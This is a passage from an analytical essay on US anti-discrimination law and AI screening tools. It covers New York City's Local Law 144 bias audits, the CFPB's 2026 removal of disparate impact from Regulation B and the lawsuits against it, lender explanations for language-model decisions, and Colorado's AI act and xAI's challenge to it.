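In another of the department's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only a quarter of the Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of the Hispanic men, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to reduce a disparity or look for a less discriminatory alternative. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether "culture fit" is relevant to the job. The department's guidance refers employers to other discrimination laws for what to do about a bad result.

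The audit doesn't cover age or disability, because the law takes its demographic categories from the annual workforce report that larger employers file with the EEOC, which covers only race, ethnicity and sex. A published audit of a Workday feature would therefore not help the applicants suing over age discrimination in *Mobley*.

Local Law 144 refers to the categories that employers are "required" to report under federal rules, but the EEOC has proposed ending the report that collects them. If no categories were required, an employer could argue that the audit had no groups left to compare. The city could reply that its own rule mentions sex and race, but listing the groups in the ordinance would be safer. The planned withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines should matter less, since the city's rule contains its own formulas.

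### What the median hides

An employer that gets a thousand applications for one job interviews only the top scorers, and the disparity at that cutoff may be much larger than at the median.

Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread, and their averages are one fifth of a standard deviation apart. The median of the whole pool is halfway between the two averages. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the lower-scoring group score above it, so the audit's impact ratio is 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85.

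Now suppose the employer uses the same model and scores but interviews only the top 5%. The cut-off is then about 1.65 standard deviations above the median, which puts it 1.55 above the higher-scoring group's average and 1.75 above the lower-scoring group's. About 6.0% of the first group and 4.0% of the second get interviews, a ratio of 0.66.

| Share of the pool above the cut-off | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
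|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve drops quickly towards the top, so a small difference between two groups' averages becomes a large difference in the share of each group above a high cut-off. Real scores can behave differently. If the lower-scoring group's scores are more spread out, that group may compare better with the other at the top than at the median. A published ratio of 0.85 is consistent with either case. The Eightfold experiment also used a median cut-off, so its ratios might be quite different for an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty.

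Language models add a further problem because they tend to give round scores, so many applicants tie. Suppose a model scores applicants from 1 to 10, and 20% get a 9 or 10, 40% get an 8, and the rest get less. The median is 8, and the formula counts only people above it, so the audit groups everyone who got an 8 with the lower scorers. The audit's cutoff is then effectively 9, even if the employer interviews everyone with an 8 or more.

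The rule sets only minimum requirements, so an auditor can also report the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. Requiring that figure would be a simple improvement, at least for employers that use a fixed cut-off.

### Audits on other employers' applicants

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. This data can come from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different types of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

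Pooling can bury one employer's disparity. Suppose a large retailer and a small law firm use the same language model, and half of each one's applicants are Black and half are white:

| Employer | Applicants | White applicants advancing | Black applicants advancing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 9,000 | 40% | 38% | 0.95 |
| Law firm | 1,000 | 40% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 40% | 36.8% | 0.92 |

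The law firm could post the 0.92 and comply with Local Law 144. The retailer would have little to complain about, but a Black applicant to the law firm would learn almost nothing about her chances.

This problem exists with any screening tool, but it is worse with a language model because each employer can write its own prompt, and the prompt strongly affects the score. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment, even the style of the job advertisement changed how the groups compared. Neither the law nor the rule mentions prompts or model updates, so it isn't clear whether a model with a new prompt is still the tool that the auditor tested. On a strict reading, an employer could rely on an eleven-month-old audit of a model that its vendor has since replaced.

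An audit on test data can represent the employer's applicants even less closely. The rule allows test data when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the department requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. If an auditor writes a set of résumés and gives every group the same qualifications, a model that ignores names will produce impact ratios close to 1. This matched-application test would miss the disparate impact that a bias audit is meant to detect.

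An audit that uses pooled or test data is therefore weak evidence about an employer with its own prompt and applicants. It might reveal that a model reacts strongly to names in almost every setting, but it cannot show that a particular employer's screen has no disparity.

Employers that want to use their own data might not have enough of it. The auditor cannot infer anyone's race or sex, such as from a name, and has to rely on what applicants disclose. Applicants whose group is unknown are counted in the summary but excluded from the ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses Local Law 144 as a case study, points out that an audit can also exclude some historical data, such as certain time periods, if the summary discloses this. It adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

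### What employers have posted

The best evidence on compliance comes from the law's first months. For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

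These numbers don't give a rate of violation. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have concluded that its tool doesn't substantially assist its decisions, or may be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The students may also have missed some notices, because they did not submit applications and so would not have seen notices sent by email.

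The audits that employers did post were favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Every general-purpose model in the Eightfold experiment had at least one ratio below that level. The comparison is rough because the tools were different, but it suggests that the published audits are not a fair sample.

A companion study by Groves and colleagues provides more direct evidence of selection. Several auditors in the study said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. Some also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions. Employers also omitted about 20% of the ratios under the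 2% exception, so small groups were often missing.

### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

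Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. They work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. The 17 violations are unproven and may involve fewer than 17 companies. But the sample makes employers in general look more compliant than they are, because all 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits and so had at least tried to comply. The check did not cover the many employers that had posted nothing.

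The department mainly waited for complaints, and it received few. When the State Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call had gone through, complaints would probably have been few, because applicants who receive no notice rarely know that software screened them. *Null Compliance* blamed the law, arguing that it gives the department no power to look for violations without a complaint. The auditors concluded that the department does have this power but rarely uses it.

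The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because most of the test calls never reached it. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations.

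A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm counts algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Enforcement of Local Law 144 now seems more likely than it did in 2025, although much of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which may give the council a basis for changing the audit rules.

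### Disclosure and the fear of lawsuits

Local Law 144 was the first law of its kind, and its supporters can fairly say that any standard was better than none. It gave auditors a common set of calculations and required employers to publish figures they would otherwise have kept private. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls it the most developed audit mandate among the American and European examples it discusses. Despite its criticism of the law, *Null Compliance* says there is value in making employers stop, measure outcomes and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told the researchers that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City.

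Whether applicants benefit when an employer drops a screening tool depends on what replaces it. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues compared, human employers penalised Black and disabled applicants more than language models did. Local Law 144 does not require an impact ratio for human recruiters, so an applicant who reads that a tool's ratio is 0.85 has no figure to compare it with for the recruiters who would otherwise have read her résumé.

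A more serious objection is that employers who comply with the law make themselves easier to sue. Suppose an audit finds that a tool passes Black applicants at 70% of the white rate. If the employer posts the audit, a rejected Black applicant can use it to start building a prima facie case before she sues. If the employer hides it, she has to sue first and then fight for the data, as the *Mobley* plaintiffs have done for years. Hiding the audit risks a fine, but enforcement has been rare, and *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients to take that risk.

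The argument is convincing, and few posted audits show bad results, which is consistent with it. But the legal risk to employers is easy to exaggerate. A ratio from pooled data may not describe the employer that posted it, and the employer can still defend the tool as job related. The federal risk has also shrunk since the study came out, because the EEOC no longer pursues disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still use a posted audit, as can the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's own discrimination law.

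One possible remedy is a safe harbour protecting employers from liability based on the audits they post. More employers would probably publish their audits, but applicants could not then use them as evidence. *Null Compliance* instead proposes extending the law to every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the output, and collecting the audits in one public repository. This approach looks better because employers could no longer avoid the law by describing the score as one factor among several, and a missing audit would be easier to notice when an employer was known to use a scoring tool.

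The researchers also suggest a minimum impact ratio. If the city set the minimum at 0.8 and kept the median formula, the tool in the earlier example would pass with 0.85, even though the employer interviewed the lower-scoring group at 66% of the other group's rate.

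## Lending: Regulation B without the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or to penalise applicants for living on public assistance or exercising certain consumer rights. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and added the other grounds in 1976. It applies to every kind of credit, including mortgages and business loans. Unlike Title VII, it has no section on disparate impact. Regulation B, the rules that implement the statute, covered disparate impact until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that provision in 2026.

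### The effects test

The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, added disparate impact in 1977 under the name "effects test". It relied on a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should take *Griggs* as a guide. A lender could defend a practice on the ground that it met a legitimate business need that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet as well.

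Because of the effects test, lenders changed how they counted untaxed income. A retired person with $2,000 a month in untaxed benefits has as much to spend as a worker who earns $2,500 and pays 20% of it in tax. A lender that compares the two figures directly will underestimate what the retired person can afford. This can happen without any intent to discriminate, and correcting it makes the lender's estimate more accurate.

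### The CFPB's reading of the statute

The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. About 64,500 people and organisations had commented on the proposal, most of them against it, but the agency adopted it unchanged. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The change follows Executive Order 14281, but the agency argues mainly from the statute's text.

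The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases that argument on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court looked for language about the consequences of an action and not just the actor's state of mind, and found it in a clause that forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Title VII similarly mentions practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, but ECOA only forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis.

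The Fair Housing Act's section on home lending poses a difficulty for the CFPB because its wording is very close to ECOA's, and the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The section forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and does not mention effects.

The CFPB answers that the home-lending section has an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected traits, which would be pointless if the section reached only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders ask about marital status or consider age in some circumstances. Those practices would otherwise be disparate treatment, so the exemptions make sense in a law that covers only disparate treatment.

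This argument is careful, and better than the agency's complaint that the old rule relied on legislative history. But the Supreme Court said very little about why the home-lending section covers disparate impact, so the CFPB has to infer the reasoning, and a court could infer it differently.

The agency adds that disparate impact liability might deter lenders from innovating and burden the developers and users of AI models that could expand credit. The critics' best evidence against this claim comes from a trade group whose members include the lending companies Upstart and Block. The group told the CFPB that disparate impact law supports a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination.

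### The critics' reply and the lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court in Washington on May 27, opened the first challenge to the rule. A California nonprofit and two firms that sell fair-lending analysis joined the suit, and the firms say they have already lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs argue that ECOA does contain language about effects, because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, the phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact. This argument is weak because people also use that phrase for intentional discrimination, and the clause the Court interpreted in *Griggs* used the words "because of".

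Other critics point to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires a court to consider how far the lender's violation was intentional. They infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB replies that the provision might refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires lenders to send notices, and a lender can easily forget to send one.

The legislative history helps the critics more. Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so the Senate report described a law that Congress was about to pass. An industry commenter had objected that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but neither passed. The current Supreme Court usually cares mainly about a statute's text, so it would probably give this history little weight.

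Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The Ninth Circuit accepted them in a 1982 case involving American Express. The Fifth Circuit did too, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed the claims were allowed without deciding the issue. By contrast, nine appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended that statute, and the Supreme Court treated the amendment as approval of those rulings.

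The plaintiffs also say that the CFPB gave too little time for comment, analysed the costs badly and had no lawfully appointed director. They could win on one of these grounds without the court ruling on what ECOA means. They did not ask for temporary relief, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither suit had produced a reported ruling on the rule by early December.

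A rejected borrower can sue her lender under ECOA without waiting for these cases, and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. But ECOA protects a lender that conforms in good faith to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could invoke this protection for any decision made since July 21. The borrower might answer that a lender can't conform to a rule about what ECOA does not prohibit. Borrowers rejected before July 21 have an easier case, because the old regulation applied then and they generally have five years to sue.

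### What remains

The rule still prohibits disparate treatment. A lender may not design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or hurt people because of a protected trait. It is therefore illegal for a bank to tell a language model to mark down applicants from certain postcodes because Black families live there. If the model learns the same pattern in training and the bank never finds out, the bank is probably not liable under the new rule. Its liability is less clear if it finds out and keeps using the model, though Judge Lin held in *Mobley* that knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

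Regulation B has separate rules for age. A lender may use age in a credit-scoring system built by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't, if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against anyone. A general-purpose language model was not built that way, so if it scores a 70-year-old's application lower because of a birth date in the file, the lender can't defend it as such a system.

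Disparate impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act for loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and for loans secured by one, including home equity lines. In *Inclusive Communities*, a Dallas nonprofit claimed that Texas had steered tax credits for low-income housing to Black neighbourhoods and away from white suburbs. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Act by five votes to four, but warned that a plaintiff must identify a policy that caused the statistical disparity. When the case went back to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had not identified one. A borrower may find causation easier to prove when the lender uses a language model, because her expert can rerun the same loan applications with a different prompt or model and see whether the disparity changes.

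On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed rescinding its 2013 regulation on how to judge disparate impact claims. HUD says courts, rather than a federal agency, should interpret disparate impact liability, as quoted in NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. A later HUD notice still describes the rescission as a proposal. Even if HUD completes it, *Inclusive Communities* will still bind the lower courts. HUD had already changed its enforcement in September 2025, when it told staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

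For credit cards, car loans, personal loans, student loans and much small-business credit, a borrower who can't prove intentional discrimination mainly has to rely on state law. Consumer Finance Monitor, an industry law blog that welcomes the CFPB's rule, warns lenders that much of the risk has moved to the states. New Jersey's regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law can too. Every state except Mississippi has some statute on credit discrimination, but not all of them clearly cover unintentional effects.

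| Claim | Loans covered | Proof of intent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under ECOA | All | Required | The model's preference may be nobody's intention |
| Disparate impact under ECOA | All | Not required | A court must reject the CFPB's reading, and the lender may plead good faith |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Not required | Age and marital status are not covered |
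| State law | Varies | Varies | Depends on where the borrower lives |

Group statistics are also harder to get for loans other than mortgages. Mortgage lenders have to collect and report applicants' race, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking, so they estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses. Several lenders' groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using these estimates to check their own decisions, and the agency declined to give guidance.

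### Explaining a refusal

Under ECOA, a lender that rejects a loan applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Title VII gives rejected job applicants no such right. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

The reasons a lender gives must be the main ones it actually used. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. With a conventional scorecard, the lender can look up which items lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model has no such list of items, and its own explanation of a score is unreliable.

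A better method is to change one item in the file and run the model again. Suppose a model scores loan files from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 60, and an applicant gets 54. Her debt payments take 45% of her income, and she has been in her job for eight months.

| Change to the file | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments at 30% of income | 61 | 7 |
| Four years in the job | 57 | 3 |
| Both | 70 | 16 |

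Debt matters more than time in the job, so a notice that listed them in that order would seem reasonable. But fixing both problems adds 16 points, while the gains from fixing each separately total only 10, because either weakness alone is enough to hold the score down. A lender therefore can't attribute an exact number of points to each. It should also repeat each run several times, since a model can give the same file different scores.

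Suppose the file also includes the applicant's letter about a missed payment, written in African American English. When the lender rewrites the letter in standard English without changing its content, the score rises to 62. Her dialect was therefore the largest single reason for the refusal, and a notice that mentioned only her debt would be false. A notice that gave the true reason would hand her strong initial evidence for a discrimination claim. A lender that never makes this comparison won't know that its notices are wrong.

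Lenders can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract figures, such as monthly income, and basing the decision on a conventional score. The model can still misread a bank statement, but the lender can check and correct the figure.

### Experiments with mortgage files

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than white applicants with otherwise identical applications. With GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant, and about 30 points higher to get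 the same rate. The gap was widest for applicants with low credit scores.

The 120-point figure depends on how much weight the model gives credit scores. If ten extra points barely raise the chance of approval, it takes many points to offset even a modest racial gap.

When the researchers told the model to decide without bias, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank considerably. This remedy is unusually easy to apply, but it might work less well for a lender whose prompt contains pages of underwriting policy, since simple instructions of this kind failed in realistic hiring prompts.

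The files in this experiment stated the applicant's race. No sensible lender would show a model that information on purpose, but a lender could do so by accident. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for government reports, and one that feeds the whole application packet into a language model may include the page that records it.

The models are also old. Most of the newer models in the hiring experiments no longer favoured white names, and even in 2023 the results on other decisions were mixed. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, some of them about finance. Without instructions about bias, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Neither experiment shows how a current model would treat a lender's own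 applicants.

ECOA gives lenders a reason to test for discrimination by making some self-tests privileged. The test must produce information the lender could not get from its loan files, and the lender must correct any likely violation it finds. Running invented mortgage files through a model with the race changed seems to qualify, but comparing the approval rates of real applicants does not, because those figures come from the loan files. Workday had no such statute to rely on in *Mobley*, but it kept its bias tests private because its lawyers had directed the testing.

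### Many models, similar accuracy

If a lender builds a hundred scoring models from the same data, many will predict defaults about equally well but differ in how many Black applicants they approve. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should therefore have a duty to search for a less discriminatory alternative before they use a model. If two models serve the business equally well, it is hard to justify using the one with the larger disparity.

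The argument is harder to make when the alternative model is slightly less accurate. Suppose a lender has 7,000 white and 3,000 Black applicants for $10,000 loans and can fund 5,000 loans. Its current model and an alternative agree on 4,700 approvals and differ on the other 300.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 56% | 36% | 0.64 | 200 |
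| Alternative | 53% | 43% | 0.81 | 205 |

The alternative approves 210 more Black applicants at the price of five more defaults. Say the 300 people whom only the current model approved had 15 defaults, and the 300 whom only the alternative approved had 20. The standard error of the difference is then

√(300 × 0.050 × 0.950 + 300 × 0.067 × 0.933) ≈ 5.7

A gap of five defaults is smaller than that, so chance could easily explain it. The lender can reply that five is still the best estimate, and that five defaults would cost $40,000 at a loss of $8,000 each. That is 0.08% of $50 million in loans, which may or may not matter to a lender with thin margins.

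In practice, the lender often doesn't know the figure of 20, because it rejected those 300 people under its current model and never saw whether they would have repaid. It would have to estimate their defaults, use records from a time when it lent more freely, or approve some of them as an experiment.

The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that removing a needless barrier to credit helps some borrowers without hurting others. That is true when the lender can make more loans. In this example the lender can't, so the alternative also approves 210 fewer white applicants. Some industry groups fear that the CFPB would treat a lender's efforts to reduce disparities as disparate treatment.

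### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented search of this kind concerned Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide on personal loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center requested quotes for borrowers who were identical except for their college. For a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's method but agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm now represents the plaintiffs in the first suit against the CFPB's rule.

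The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified alternative models that would reduce the gap. The monitor and Upstart then disagreed about how well an alternative had to perform. The monitor proposed accepting a small measured loss of accuracy if the loss fell within the statistical uncertainty of the current model's performance. Upstart did not accept this standard, and the monitor's final report in 2024 recorded an impasse.

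The monitor's proposal is sensible for a single choice, because nobody should reject a fairer model over a difference in accuracy that may be noise. But a lender that gives up a little accuracy with every update, always within the margin of error, could end up with a noticeably worse model. It could prevent this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the last one. A standard that allows no loss seems worse than the monitor's proposal, since some tiny difference will nearly always favour the model the lender already has.

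Regulation B never resolved the dispute. The old test depended on whether the lender could reasonably achieve its purpose "as well" by other means, and either side could cite that wording in its favor.

A lender that uses a language model has more alternatives to try than Upstart did, and most are easy to try. It can switch models, reword the prompt, or change the input, for example by removing letters and addresses and keeping the income figures. It can also lower the cut-off for everyone, which usually raises the impact ratio but lets in riskier borrowers. If a mortgage lender's model behaved like the ones Bowen and colleagues tested, instructing it to avoid bias would be another alternative, and a plaintiff would ask why the lender had never tried it.

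As in a validation study, the lender should choose the prompt using one set of files and measure accuracy and disparity on another, so that it doesn't mistake a chance result for an improvement.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts's investigation of Earnest, a company that refinances student loans, also involved colleges. Earnest's model used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that this variable hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. A borrower with a good salary and a clean payment record could score worse because other people from her college had defaulted.

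Campbell also challenged a rule, in use until 2023, that automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million. It agreed to adopt written policies for its models, test them regularly for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. No court decided whether the default-rate variable was unlawful or whether Earnest could have justified it.

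The default rate probably helps predict repayment, so the hard question would have been how much it added once the model included the borrower's own income and payment history. Earnest could have answered that by removing the variable and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover unsecured student loans, and the CFPB no longer recognises disparate impact under ECOA. But Campbell also relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB's rule does not change.

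## Colorado's law, the xAI lawsuit and other states

Massachusetts relied on general statutes against Earnest. In 2024, Colorado instead passed a law specifically about discrimination by AI systems, covering hiring, lending and several other types of decisions. The state never enforced it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. By mid-May, the legislature had replaced it with a law that mostly requires notices and records. Several other states have put rules on AI into their ordinary civil rights laws, which are harder for the federal government to attack.

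### The duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's jobs, loans or homes. Vendors and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It protected more groups than Title VII does, including people with limited English.

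Under the Colorado act, an employer would have been liable only for failing to take reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, whereas *Griggs* allows liability for a disparity the employer could not have foreseen. But an employer could have broken the Colorado law before rejecting anyone.

Much of the act described what a careful deployer does. An employer that ranked applicants with a language model would have needed a risk management policy modelled on a recognised framework and an impact assessment every year, with another assessment within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment would have had to cover the system's purpose and data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about that risk. An employer that discovered the system had caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Employers with fewer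 than 50 staff could have skipped the policy and the assessment under certain conditions.

The act did not prescribe a calculation, so an assessment could have been vaguer than a New York City bias audit. But the assessment had to cover age and disability, which the city's audits leave out.

In return, employers and vendors got legal protection. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met these requirements, the court had to presume that the deployer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the presumption was available in every case under it. It did not apply when a rejected applicant sued under Title VII or Colorado's own civil rights law.

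### The case against the act

xAI develops the language model Grok. To show that the act applied to it, xAI's complaint of April 9 states that human resources staff can use Grok to screen and summarise résumés, and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. It puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

xAI relies mainly on the First Amendment. It treats Grok's output as its own speech and argues that the act would force it to train Grok to repeat the state's views on racial justice. It also argues that the act regulates business outside Colorado, that terms such as "historical discrimination" are too vague, and that the act violates equal protection by forbidding some discrimination while allowing other discrimination.

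The equal protection claim concerns an exemption in the act, which covered the use of a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case to make the equal protection argument. This was the department's first intervention against a state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, the department predicts that deployers will adjust their systems until disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Office of Legal Counsel made much the same argument about Title VII in June.

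### What its defenders can answer

Colorado has not had to answer the complaint, because the court suspended the deadlines. Defending the act would be awkward for state officials, because Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the defendant, had called it "really problematic".

Several of the objections still have answers in the act's text. Its definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so an employer that could justify a disparity under existing law did not have to remove it. An employer could also reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score by race, for instance by dropping a criterion unrelated to the job. The Justice Department objects that employers would have to act before any court had found their results unlawful, but that is true of every discrimination law.

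Its concern about pressure is more reasonable, but the presumption of care reduced that pressure because employers earned the presumption mainly by following the required procedures, and the act set no numerical targets for them.

xAI's introduction and the Justice Department's announcement both make the exemption sound broader than it was. They quote the words about diversity and historical discrimination but leave out the words about expanding a pool. An employer could have used a model to find colleges where it had never recruited. The exemption did not cover a model that gave Black applicants extra points when the employer chose whom to hire.

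On free speech, defenders can argue that a hiring score is part of a decision, and that a state may forbid discriminatory decisions even when people make them with words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a law against race discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. This argument is strong for a tool that ranks applicants, but weaker for a general-purpose model if the vendor can reduce the risk of discrimination in hiring only by retraining the model for every user. Often, though, a vendor could change the instructions in its hiring product instead.

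xAI has a better argument about the public statements the act required, because a vendor had to explain how it managed a risk that it might not accept as a problem. A similar dispute is further along in California, where xAI is challenging a law on generative AI transparency. The trial court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Knight First Amendment Institute has told the appeals court that laws requiring accurate information about a commercial product deserve only relaxed review. A list of training data fits that description more easily than a company's assessment of its own discrimination risks.

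The argument about business outside Colorado looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

### The stay and the new act

No judge has ruled on xAI's claims. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case with both sides' agreement. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and it had not done so by mid-November.

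Polis signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The old act was due to start on June 30, 2026. The new act's wording also seems to delay the old act's repeal until January, so the old duties may technically have applied since June 30. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the old act "never implemented" in *A view from DC*, which is right in practice because the stay stopped the only official who could enforce the act from doing so.

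The stay will also leave a gap in enforcement of the new act. Suppose the attorney general adopts final rules on December 31, xAI files its request on January 28, and the court rules on April 1. An employer that sends no notices in February will have broken the law, but the attorney general can't penalise it for that unless the court changes its order. The order protects every employer and lender, not only xAI.

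The state published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Weiser's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a firmer commitment of at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

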